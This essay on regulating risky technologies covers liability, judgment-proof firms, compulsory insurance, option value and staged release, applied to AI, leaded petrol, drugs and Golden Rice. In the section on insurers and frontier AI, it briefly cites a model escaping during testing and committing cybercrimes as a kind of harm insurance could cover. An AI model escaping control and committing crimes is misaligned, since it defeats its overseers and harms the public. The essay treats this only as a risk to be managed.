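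Their rule probably would not have stopped the two great chemical mistakes of the twentieth century, CFCs and leaded petrol. The rule applies only when someone suspects a global risk, and nobody did when CFCs went on sale. People suspected from the start that leaded petrol could cause poisoning, but nobody expected that to destroy a society. The rule fits mirror bacteria much better. They would multiply, the suspected harm could reach most of the living world, and scientists have described step by step how that might happen. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis leads to the same conclusion about mirror bacteria without assuming infinite harm.

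## Liability and insurance when losses exceed what anyone can pay

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. The threat of a lawsuit can therefore make people safer before anything goes wrong, without requiring companies to get a regulator's permission to release a product. That is much of the appeal of leaving technology harms to the courts, as Thierer mostly would. But the threat weakens when a harm is too large for the company to pay for, as catastrophic harms are by definition.

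### When lawsuits work better than rules

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the standard comparison of liability and safety regulation. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), which a law journal published the following year, he identifies four things that determine which is better:

- **Knowledge of the risk.** A firm usually knows its own product better than an agency does. Sometimes the agency knows more, for instance about a chemical's long-term effects.
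- **Ability to pay.** A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it.
- **Chance of a lawsuit.** The same is true of a firm that might never face a claim.
- **Administrative cost.** Lawsuits cost money mainly after someone is harmed, while inspectors need paying every year. But lawsuits are expensive: by some American estimates, the system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that reaches a victim.

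A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), turns the first three into a formal model. Suppose a firm spends x on precautions, which reduces the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. Society wants the firm to choose the x that minimises

x + p(x) × h

The firm has assets y, and if it causes an accident it faces a lawsuit with probability q. It can't lose more than it has, so it minimises

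x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

If a lawsuit is certain and the firm can pay in full, the firm takes exactly the precautions society would want, and no regulator could improve on that. An agency that can't tell one firm's risks from another's has to set a single standard, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. But as the chance of a lawsuit or the firm's ability to pay falls, the firm spends less on precautions, and below some point even a single standard works better than liability.

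### A precaution the firm won't buy

A firm is judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the damages it could owe. Large firms can be judgment-proof too if the accident is big enough. Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets runs a 1 per cent risk of an accident that would cost $1 trillion, and could halve the risk by spending $1 billion. The precaution would reduce society's expected loss from $10 billion to $5 billion, a saving of five times its cost. But the firm can lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss would fall from $100 million to $50 million. The firm would not spend $1 billion for that reduction.

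| What the firm has to lose | What the precaution saves the firm |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | $50 million |
| $100 billion | $500 million |
| $200 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion |

Liability would lead a firm to buy this precaution even if it couldn't pay the full $1 trillion, as long as it had more than $200 billion at stake. But the firm would still reject an equally effective precaution that cost $3 billion, even though society would want that one too.

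A small effect works in the other direction. Precautions are slightly cheaper for a firm that might go bankrupt, because it can't lose in court the money it has already spent on safety. In this example, the firm would have $9 billion left to lose after paying for the precaution, so its saving rises from $50 million to $55 million. The effect is trivial when accidents are this unlikely.

Liability does even less to make an accident less severe. If the same firm could limit the damage to $100 billion instead of $1 trillion, society's expected loss would fall by $9 billion, but the firm would save nothing, because either accident would bankrupt it. In his Noema magazine article *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Once the damages exceed what the company and its insurers can pay, the company has no financial reason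 to care whether the system might kill more.

### No proof, no claimant, no court

A firm also has less incentive to take precautions when it is less likely to be sued. If the firm in the example thought it had only an even chance of facing a lawsuit, the precaution would save it $25 million. Shavell expects this problem mainly with health and environmental risks, where victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source or may each have lost too little to go to court. Leaded petrol had both problems. Nobody could show which refinery's lead had lowered a particular child's IQ by two or three points, and few parents would have known they had a reason to sue.

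Courts can compensate for missed lawsuits by awarding more in successful ones. If victims sue only a tenth of the time, damages of ten times the harm restore the firm's incentive to prevent it. This doesn't work on a firm that already couldn't pay the ordinary damages, and it fails completely if the chance of a successful suit is zero. After human extinction there would be no claimant and no court, so the prospect of liability for it can't influence anyone.

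Less extreme disasters might also go unpunished. A commenter on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his own work, suggested that nobody may dare to raise the matter when there are a million victims, although the family of a single victim will sue. People do sue after disasters, so that seems too cynical as a general rule. But a government might well protect a company it depended on, and a company that expects a rescue has less to fear from the courts.

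### Making firms insure

The usual remedy for a judgment-proof firm is compulsory insurance. An insurer that has to pay for the accident will charge a premium that reflects the risk, and the firm pays that premium every year whether or not anything goes wrong. In the example, a fair premium for $1 trillion of cover would be $10 billion, or $5 billion with the precaution in place, so the firm would take the precaution, provided the insurer could verify it. The law has to compel the purchase because a firm has little reason to insure against losses it would avoid paying by going bankrupt.

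There is some evidence that compulsory financial cover works for ordinary industrial risks. Judson Boomhower found that when Texas made oil and gas producers carry cover for environmental damage, small firms' environmental records improved substantially. Many of the smallest producers left the industry, as one would expect if they had been profitable only because others bore part of their costs.

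No one sells enough insurance to cover a trillion-dollar accident. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that the most any company can buy on the commercial market, across several policies, is no more than $20 billion. All American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of surplus to pay unexpected claims on everything they cover. If the firm bought $20 billion of cover at a fair price and kept its own $10 billion at risk, the precaution would save it $150 million, which is three times as much as before but still far less than the precaution costs.

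Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else will pay. It makes the public safer only if the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh this effect. An insurer can charge careless clients more, inspect them, refuse to cover them, or pay for research that no single client would fund. American car insurers, for example, jointly finance an institute that crash-tests vehicles and publishes the results. A compensation fund that makes no such efforts does much less to prevent harm. The US oil spill fund can pay victims, but it raises money through a fixed tax on each barrel, so companies pay the same rate however careful they are.

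### The nuclear precedent

The most developed scheme for losses beyond the reach of private insurance is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because companies were unwilling to build reactors if an accident could bankrupt them. It pays for an accident in layers. These are the 2024 figures:

1. The operator's private insurance pays the first $500 million.
2. Every operator in the country then contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments. With 95 reactors, this comes to almost $16 billion.
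3. Above the resulting total of roughly $16.3 billion, the operators owe nothing more. The Act commits Congress to take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate the public, but it doesn't set aside any money.

The second layer gives each operator a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants. The private insurance comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies with no competitor for this cover. Trout thinks the monopoly is one reason the pool puts so much effort into preventing accidents. An insurer with competitors can pay to make a client safer and then lose that client to a rival offering a lower premium.

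Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, and no American accident has ever required the second layer. A severe accident could require far more than both layers provide. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, or more than eleven times the American cap. Taxpayers or victims would bear the rest of such a loss, so the cap amounts to a subsidy.

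People who want liability to govern dangerous technologies sometimes treat the Act as a model, but Congress added it to a licensing system rather than replacing one with it. Nobody may run a reactor without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval. The industry itself said that unlimited liability would have kept nuclear power off the market just as a ban would have, which is a warning for those who want unlimited liability.

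### Charging for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would be impossible. Because courts couldn't make a developer pay after such a catastrophe, Weil proposes that they award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss, when its system causes a smaller accident that could have been much worse.

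He also wants developers to face strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove negligence. American courts already apply it to people who use dynamite or keep tigers, and Weil thinks building the most capable AI systems is comparable because it can endanger others even when developers are careful. Harvard College's (2026) notice of a talk by Weil also describes a requirement for liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

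The award for a near miss should make the firm's expected liability equal the expected loss from the catastrophe. If a catastrophe with loss L has probability c, and a near miss has probability n, the award A has to satisfy n × A = c × L. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of a $1 trillion loss makes c × L $10 billion. If near misses are ten times as likely as the catastrophe, n is 10%, and each near miss should cost the firm $100 billion.

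The firm has only $10 billion, so it may again be unable to pay. A firm can pay the full award only if near misses are at least L/y times as likely as the catastrophe, which here means a hundred times. A partial award would still help. If a near miss with a 10 per cent chance cost the firm everything it had, and the precaution halved that chance too, the precaution would save the firm about $550 million, eleven times as much as before. Compulsory insurance could increase what the firm can pay, although some American states don't allow insurance against punitive damages.

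One objection is that developers would learn to prevent the near misses and leave the catastrophic risk as it was. A company might train its system to avoid small, embarrassing accidents, which would remove the warnings those accidents provide. Weil agrees that this could happen, and proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced the large risk. That is the right principle, but a court would have to estimate how much each precaution affects the probability of something that has never happened. Two honest experts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, and the award would differ by the same factor.

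The law is another obstacle, because the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. A near miss that did $100 million of harm could rarely cost a developer more than about $1 billion in total. Weil accepts that current law greatly restricts such awards and wants to change it. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, most of his critics doubt either that AI could be catastrophic or that his reforms could pass, and fewer dispute that the reforms would help if AI were that dangerous and they did pass.

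Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung dispute how much liability would help, and see it as a way to fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. This is true of risks that give frequent, visible warnings, but a catastrophe that came without any warning would never trigger an award.

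### Insurers and frontier AI

Trout examines whether insurers could act as regulators of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Trout works for a company that insures AI products and so has an interest in the answer, but acknowledges the limits of insurance. Trout finds it most promising for large, sudden accidents that hurt people other than the customer, such as a model escaping during testing and committing serious cybercrimes. Bystanders, unlike customers, can't punish an unsafe product by buying from someone else. Insurance is weak where the harm is diffuse or slow, or where nobody can establish who caused it, because it covers only what a court would make the company pay. It also doesn't cover deliberate wrongdoing by the policyholder.

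Ability to pay is only part of the problem. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion claim. Smaller developers probably couldn't have in mid-2025, when Trout collected the figures, but those figures are already out of date. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which Trout puts at about $2 billion, has since grown many times over. Trout is more worried about problems that larger revenues don't solve: competition pushes developers to neglect safety, rivals get some of the benefits of safety research, and founders are overconfident.

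Insurers are moving away from covering AI risk. Existing policies probably cover most of the small AI accidents seen so far, but they almost always exclude war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers have also begun to exclude AI by name. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

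Trout therefore proposes requiring a handful of leading developers to each carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks, from a financially strong insurer that the developer doesn't own. Conversations with insurers suggest that few would offer more than $500 million, so the developers would have to set up a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), or the government would make insurance companies form a pool. A broader mandate with a limit of around $100 million would accomplish little, since insurers would compete for the business and mostly wait to see what went wrong.

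Insurers may not be able to price the policy. Trout's review of past catastrophes finds that they do reasonably well with dangers they have thought of. In 2017, the year of NotPetya, for example, American cyber insurers paid out only 32 per cent of their premiums in claims. But insurers do badly with dangers they have overlooked. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and coped with COVID-19, while property insurers, who hadn't realised they were exposed, lost heavily. Because insurance is a form of anticipation, Wildavsky's doubts about forecasting apply to it too.

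Legislators have so far done more to make AI developers disclose risks than to make them pay for harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Both laws define catastrophe by the number of casualties or the dollar value of damage. Neither gives victims a new right to sue, and California caps fines at $1 million per violation. In 2025, the European Commission abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove a developer's fault. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which will apply to products sold from December 2026, treats software as a product. Victims won't have to prove negligence, but they will still have to show that a defect caused their injury.

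### How much the courts can do

Shavell's model suggests that if firms can pay for most of the harm they might do and will probably be sued for it, the best policy combines liability with a safety standard, which can be lower than it would be without lawsuits. The firms that pose the greatest risks then do more than the standard requires, because they have the most to lose in court. This supports a good deal of what advocates of permissionless innovation want. Regulators can often let manufacturers of cars or household goods decide how to make them safe, as long as victims can identify the manufacturer and it has the money to pay them.

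Even then, liability works only if the firm recognises the danger, which Knight Capital failed to do with its own money at risk. In Shavell's model, a regulatory standard can correct this mistake if the regulator understands a risk that firms underestimate.

In the model, liability adds nothing to the effect of a standard when the possible harm is many times larger than the firm's assets. Insurance and punitive damages can extend the range of harms that courts deter, but a legislature has to arrange them before the accident. Compulsory insurance is also a form of permission, since a developer that no insurer will cover can't lawfully operate. Someone who distrusts government agencies may prefer that insurers make this decision, because they lose money if they are too lax and lose customers if they are too strict. But an insurer with $20 billion at stake in a trillion-dollar accident has much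 the same problem as the firm, because almost all of the loss would fall on others.

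## When it pays to wait for information before releasing a technology

A company that holds a technology back can still release it later, but if it releases the technology now and the damage turns out to be permanent, nobody can undo it. This is a reason to wait only if people will know more by the end of the wait. In the 1970s, economists studying forests and motorways worked out how strong this reason is, and some economists have recently applied the same reasoning to AI.

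### What an open choice is worth

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked how much of a tract of wild land a society should develop when it doesn't know how much it will value the land later. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) studied a similar problem, a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

The core of the argument is short if the choice is all or nothing. Let B₁ be the gain from developing the land in the first period, compared with leaving it alone. Let B₂ be the gain in the second period, which is uncertain and may be negative. Developing now is worth B₁ + E[B₂], where E means the average over the possible outcomes. A society that waits will learn B₂ first and develop only if it is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(B₂, 0)]. Developing now is therefore better only if

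B₁ > E[max(−B₂, 0)]

The right-hand side is the expected loss from being unable to undo the development when people would want to. A planner who uses only the average of B₂ misses this loss, because the average leaves out the chance to decide differently once the facts are known. Henry proved that such a planner makes irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

Option value is how much more waiting is worth when people might learn something in the meantime, or E[max(B₂, 0)] − max(E[B₂], 0). It can't be negative, since people can ignore what they learn. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis calls it "quasi-option value" and lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more as its requirements. If there is no opportunity to learn more, waiting has no option value, even if the harm would be permanent.

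The prospect of learning doesn't always favour developing less land, however, if planners can develop any amount and the benefits don't rise in proportion to the amount developed. Fisher and Michael Hanemann later pointed out that developing a little land may produce the information planners are waiting for.

Sunstein built two rules for regulators on this theory. The first is to spend something extra to keep options open when a harm may be irreversible and knowledge may improve. The second is to give a catastrophe more weight than its probability multiplied by its direct losses, because a disaster can also wreck the institutions that people would need to recover from it. Only the first rule depends on information arriving in time. Under both rules, he wants regulators to count the costs of the precaution.

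### One technology, three answers

Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and has a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. Suppose also that the future counts as much as the present and that everyone is risk-neutral.

(a) If the technology is harmful, releasing it causes a permanent loss of 150. After the first period, everyone learns whether it is harmful, even if nobody has used it.

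- Release now: 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 = 5
- Wait: nothing in the first period, then 0.9 × 10 = 9

(b) People learn at the same time, but the supplier can withdraw a harmful product after the first period, which limits the loss to 30.

- Release now: 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 16
- Wait: 9, as before

(c) The loss is permanent, as in (a), but the danger shows only through use.

- Release now: 5, as in (a)
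- Wait: people know no more in the second period than in the first. Releasing then would be worth 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −5, so they never release it and get 0.

So waiting is better in (a), and releasing at once is better in (b) and (c). The test from Arrow, Fisher and Henry gives the same answers for (a) and (b). It compares the first-period gain from releasing now, which is 10, with the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. That loss is 14 in (a), where there is a one-in-ten chance of society ending up 140 worse off, and 3 in (b).

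Under Sunstein's first rule, a regulator in (a) should be willing to give up as much as 4, the difference between 9 and 5, to postpone the release. In (c) it gives no reason to give up anything. The second rule could still change the decision in (c). If the regulator counts the loss of 150 as more than 200 because it would be a catastrophe, releasing has a negative value. In (b), waiting becomes the better choice only if the regulator counts the loss of 30 as more than 100.

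Releasing is the better choice in version (c) only because two periods of benefit outweigh a 10 per cent chance of losing 150. Learning by trial and error doesn't help, because by the time users discover the danger, the loss is permanent. People can benefit from what use reveals only if they start on a small scale.

### Limited trials as a fourth choice

Suppose a tenth of the users try the technology in the first period. The trial does a tenth of the good and a tenth of the possible harm, and reveals for certain whether the technology is dangerous. In (a) and (c) the value is the sum of:

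- 1 from the trial in the first period
- 0.9 × 10 = 9 from full release if the technology is safe
- 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 from the trial users, who can't undo a harmful technology and so keep using it
- −0.1 × 15 = −1.5 from the harm to them

The total is 8.6. In (b), where the supplier can also withdraw the product from the trial users, the trial is worth 1 + 9 − 0.1 × 3 = 9.7.

| Version | Release now | Wait | Limited trial |
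|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Permanent harm, time reveals it | 5 | **9** | 8.6 |
| (b) Supplier can withdraw the product | **16** | 9 | 9.7 |
| (c) Permanent harm, only use reveals it | 5 | 0 | **8.6** |

Each choice is now the best one in at least one case. The trial is also fairly safe for someone who can't tell (a) from (c), since it does only 0.4 worse than waiting in (a) and 8.6 better in (c).

But the trial has to detect the danger. If it does so with probability s, and people release the technology whenever the trial finds nothing, the plan is worth −4 + 12.6 × s. This is better than releasing the technology to everyone at once only if s is above about 71 per cent. The harm during the trial also has to be proportional to the trial's size. If the trial users could cause the full loss of 150, as they might with a technology that copies itself, the plan would be worth −4.9 even with perfect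 detection.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A company can deploy it at once, wait, or pay a limited cost for a pilot and deploy fully only if that looks profitable. A company that waits learns how far AI improves, while one that runs a pilot learns how to use AI in its own business. The model covers profits but not harm to the public. However, the paper includes a warning that also applies to public trials. A series of steps is a real option only if the possible loss is bounded and the later decision could go either way, so a pilot that everybody knows will end in a launch doesn't qualify.

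### Acemoglu and Lensman on gradual adoption

Version (a) is closest to the model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), which was built with AI in mind. Each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at some unknown date. If it does, each sector that has switched may be unable to switch back, and a sector that can't switch back suffers damage in proportion to the new technology's capability. Each year without a disaster makes a disaster less likely.

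A planner should switch a sector to the new technology only when

yearly gain > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

This test has the same form as the 1974 one. More sectors pass it as the perceived danger falls and the technology improves. Sectors where misuse would do the least damage adopt the technology first, and adoption usually starts slowly and then speeds up.

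Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example in which the initial probability of a disaster is 20 per cent. If the disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the new technology could not then stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times their output. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent. With these numbers, full adoption takes about 40 years. The estimated probability that a disaster is coming falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one, and to about 3 per cent after 40.

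If the new technology grows by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A better technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage grows along with its capability. Faster growth also makes the distant future more important relative to the next few years, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of the total benefit. Faster growth justifies slower adoption only when the damage in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there. When the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

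These long delays depend heavily on the chosen numbers. The model assumes that the two technologies start out equally good, so early adopters gain almost nothing. With growth of 2.6 per cent, its formula gives a wait of about 18 years even for the safest sectors. A technology that was much better from the start would pass the test earlier.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a technology too soon because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since the sectors that do the most public harm can be those where companies lose little. Separate taxes for each sector would correct this, but a government would need to know a lot about each one. A simpler policy is to let low-damage sectors choose freely and bar the others from adopting until the risk has fallen. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that whenever companies bear less than the full damage,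 some version of this policy improves on leaving them alone. But the regulator still has to know roughly which uses are dangerous, and Wildavsky doubted that anyone would know this.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They justify this by arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They accept that early adoption might teach people more, but leave that for later work.

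### Gans on learning through adoption

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) replaces that assumption in a two-period model. AI brings a benefit b per unit of adoption and, if it is harmful, damage d, which is greater than b. A planner initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ. If it is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so the planner learns nothing if nobody adopts it.

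If people can abandon AI later, adoption should be all or nothing. Full adoption is worth b − μd in the first period. In the second it is worth (1 − μ)b, because the planner drops AI if it proves harmful. With δ as the weight on the second period, full adoption pays if

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

(Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs imply a plus.) Suppose b is 10, d is 30 and both periods count equally. A planner who couldn't learn would reject AI if the chance of harm were above one in three, but one who learns from use should accept it up to one in two. At 40 per cent, for example, adoption loses 2 on average in the first period and gains 6 in the second.

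If adoption is irreversible, the effect of learning depends on the planner's starting view. A planner who would otherwise have adopted AI everywhere has reason to hold off in some areas. One who would have rejected it may have reason to adopt it in some areas, since good news would justify expanding its use. Gans also covers "lab learning", which Acemoglu and Lensman assume.

| How people learn | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
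|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

The table compares early adoption with what the same planner would choose if learning were impossible. Irreversibility is thus a reason for an optimist to slow down, regardless of how people learn. Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is narrower than the two papers' titles suggest and mostly concerns reversible harms.

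*The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a newspaper commentary by Gans for Project Syndicate, recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage. This is hard to reconcile with the model, in which small experiments reveal very little. If the chance of detecting the danger in the worked example equals the share of users in the trial, a trial with a tenth of users finds it only a tenth of the time. Running that trial and then releasing the technology would be worth −2.7 in version (c). The best trial would include about 86 per cent of users and be worth 5.3, hardly more than the 5 from releasing the technology to everyone.

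### Jones on how much risk to accept

Neither of these models covers extinction, which leaves no second period in which to use what people have learned. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) asks what risk of ending humanity a society should accept in return for much faster growth. In the first of its two models, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent for each year of use and carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone. Jones says the risk figure is made up, and chose the high growth figure to give AI the benefit of the doubt.

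Society should keep using AI until a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is worth more than the annual growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction. With 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk, that threshold is ten. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. How soon it reaches ten depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with γ. When γ is 1 (log utility), consumption has to rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years and brings a 33 per cent total risk of extinction. When γ is 2, consumption has to rise only 57 per cent, which takes four and a half years at a total risk of about 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the threshold falls to five, below today's value of six, so society shouldn't use AI at all in either case.

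The second model assumes a one-time risk of extinction at the start. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting for growth of 10 per cent a year instead of 2, for the same growth plus average lifespans of 200 years instead of 100, and for immediate infinite consumption with normal lifespans.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
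| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit, so even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives matter far more, because gains in lifespan and losses from extinction are both measured in years of life. A separate argument against delay is that people die while a society waits for medicine that would lengthen lives. In slides from a talk, Jones (2025) restated the 33 per cent result and wondered whether entrepreneurs are not very risk averse. If so, they might accept gambles on everyone's behalf that most people would refuse.

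Jones counts a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since either way each person has a 10 per cent chance of dying. Someone who follows Sunstein's second rule would accept less risk than the table allows, and someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad, as in the argument from ruin, would accept no risk at all.

These cut-offs apply only once further waiting won't make AI safer. Jones leaves out the option of delaying until the risk is lower, but says delay might be best while safety research is still reducing the risk. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added the option of a pause to Jones's model. A coding error affected its original pause results. In the corrected results from August 2025, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

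### Study, use and the size of a trial

Whether people learn anything by waiting depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory study works best for products that behave the same way outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials mostly do, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still affect society once everyone uses it. AI may discourage students by making their coursework hard to assess, but give them personal tuition in the longer run. A test in one classroom can't show which effect is larger.

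Researchers have nevertheless found some of the largest dangers before users did, including those of CFCs and leaded petrol. But a pause without adequate research leaves society close to version (c), where waiting is worth nothing. The 1925 suspension of leaded petrol sales, for example, lasted about eight months and ended with a study too short to settle whether the fuel was safe.

With AI, researchers may also need a capable system before they can study its dangers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when a developer should pause development for extra safety research. Pausing early protects more of the later development, but pausing later might achieve more, because stronger models can help with the research and less of what is learned goes out of date. Stronger models are also more dangerous during the pause, however. If safety research is equally productive at every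 stage and its results stay useful, the developer should pause early. Postponing the research is worthwhile only if stronger models make it more productive and early findings would have lost their value, and even then the added danger may outweigh the gain.

Gans assumes that detection in a trial depends on the share of people using a technology. This seems too pessimistic for harms that strike individuals, because detecting them depends on the number of people in the trial. One per cent of 100 million customers is a million people, which is probably enough to reveal even a rare harm if it is quick and distinctive. Adding more people doesn't help much when a harm takes years to appear, as the withdrawn skin gel Picato showed.

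The assumption can also be too hopeful, because some harms appear only above a certain scale. For instance, false news stories may do little damage until they outnumber the true ones, and trading programs may be safe until most of the market uses them. Even a trial with half the population might miss such harms. A staged release still helps if someone watches for trouble at every stage and can stop the next one. But each stage has to be small enough that people can survive its harms, and the last step to full use is always partly untested. A technology that spreads by itself can't be released on a small scale, so people have to learn what they can by studying it before the first release.

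## Whether delaying a beneficial technology is itself an irreversible harm

Studying a technology before releasing it takes time, and some people who needed it may die while they wait. Delaying a cure by a year keeps society's options open, but a patient with six months to live would miss the treatment. Anyone who favours restraint because some harms can't be undone therefore has to count the irreversible harms of restraint too.

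The harms of delay are hard to see. If a drug kills a thousand people, investigators can trace at least some of the deaths to it, and newspapers can name the victims. But when a regulator holds back a drug that would have saved a thousand people, their death certificates list only the disease, and even their families don't know that the drug would have saved them. A regulator who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to wait too long. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applies the same argument to AI.

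Delaying a beneficial technology does irreversible harm, but not always as much as a catastrophe that restraint might prevent, despite what advocates of speed often say. Some delays also can't be ended at any time, contrary to a common claim by advocates of restraint. To measure the harm, researchers have to compare the delay with a world in which people got the technology sooner, so their estimates depend on what they assume about that world.

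### Drug lag

Until 1962 an American company could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying to the FDA, unless the agency objected. Then it emerged that thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, had caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children. Congress ended the automatic approval and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated what this law had cost. He used data from before 1962 to model how many new drugs companies would introduce for a market of a given size, then applied the model to later years. It predicted about 40 new drugs a year, but only about 16 appeared. Peltzman found little evidence that the law had kept out mainly useless drugs, and he estimated that its net cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

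His comparison assumes that companies would otherwise have kept inventing drugs at the old rate. That is doubtful, since the number of new drugs had been falling for two or three years before the law passed. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas used Britain as the comparison and reported that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Much of the decline therefore probably had other causes, but the American law seems to have made it worse.

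"Drug lag" occurs when drugs reach a country later than they reach others. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971. Of the drugs that both countries eventually had, about twice as many became available first in Britain as in the United States. The comparison doesn't measure how many Americans died waiting for these drugs, and British patients were also the first to suffer any side effects.

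In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and review times fell by roughly half over the next decade. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that, compared with reviews at the old speed, faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000. The comparison depends heavily on one drug, rofecoxib. David Graham's higher estimates of its harm imply far more than 56,000 lost years, although a slower review might not have detected the danger either.

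The victims of delay are sometimes visible. AIDS patients and their supporters protested at the FDA's headquarters in October 1988 to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency introduced accelerated approval four years later. Some delays do prevent the harm they were meant to prevent. Few American children were affected by thalidomide because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking its distributor for better evidence until the company gave up seeking approval.

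### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization estimates that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within twelve months. Scientists had a prototype in 1999, but no country approved the rice for commercial growing until the Philippines did in 2021.

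Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that delaying Golden Rice between 2002 and 2012 led to the loss of 1,424,680 disability-adjusted life years in India. This measure adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with illness, weighted by its severity. The Genetic Literacy Project (2014) wrongly reported the figure in a headline as 1.4 million lives.

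A rough calculation from the paper's figures gives a much lower death toll. Each year, India was losing about 2.3 million life years to vitamin A deficiency, which killed about 71,600 children. In the paper's pessimistic scenario, Golden Rice would save about 204,000 of those life years, or 9 per cent. If deaths fell by the same share, the rice would save about 6,400 children a year, or 64,000 in a decade.

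The headline also said the opposition had cost almost $2 billion. The paper's figure is $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year. In the model, the Indian government's delay makes sense only if it expected the rice to impose costs of at least that much. The estimated loss from waiting ten years was $707 million, with each life year valued at only $500.

Wesseler and Zilberman calculated the loss of 1.4 million life years by treating the rice as a permanent stream of benefits and delaying its start by ten years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the delay removes about a quarter of the stream's value. Without discounting, the loss is 2.04 million life years. They apply the average yearly benefit from the first year, so if farmers had adopted the seed gradually, part of the loss would have come after 2012.

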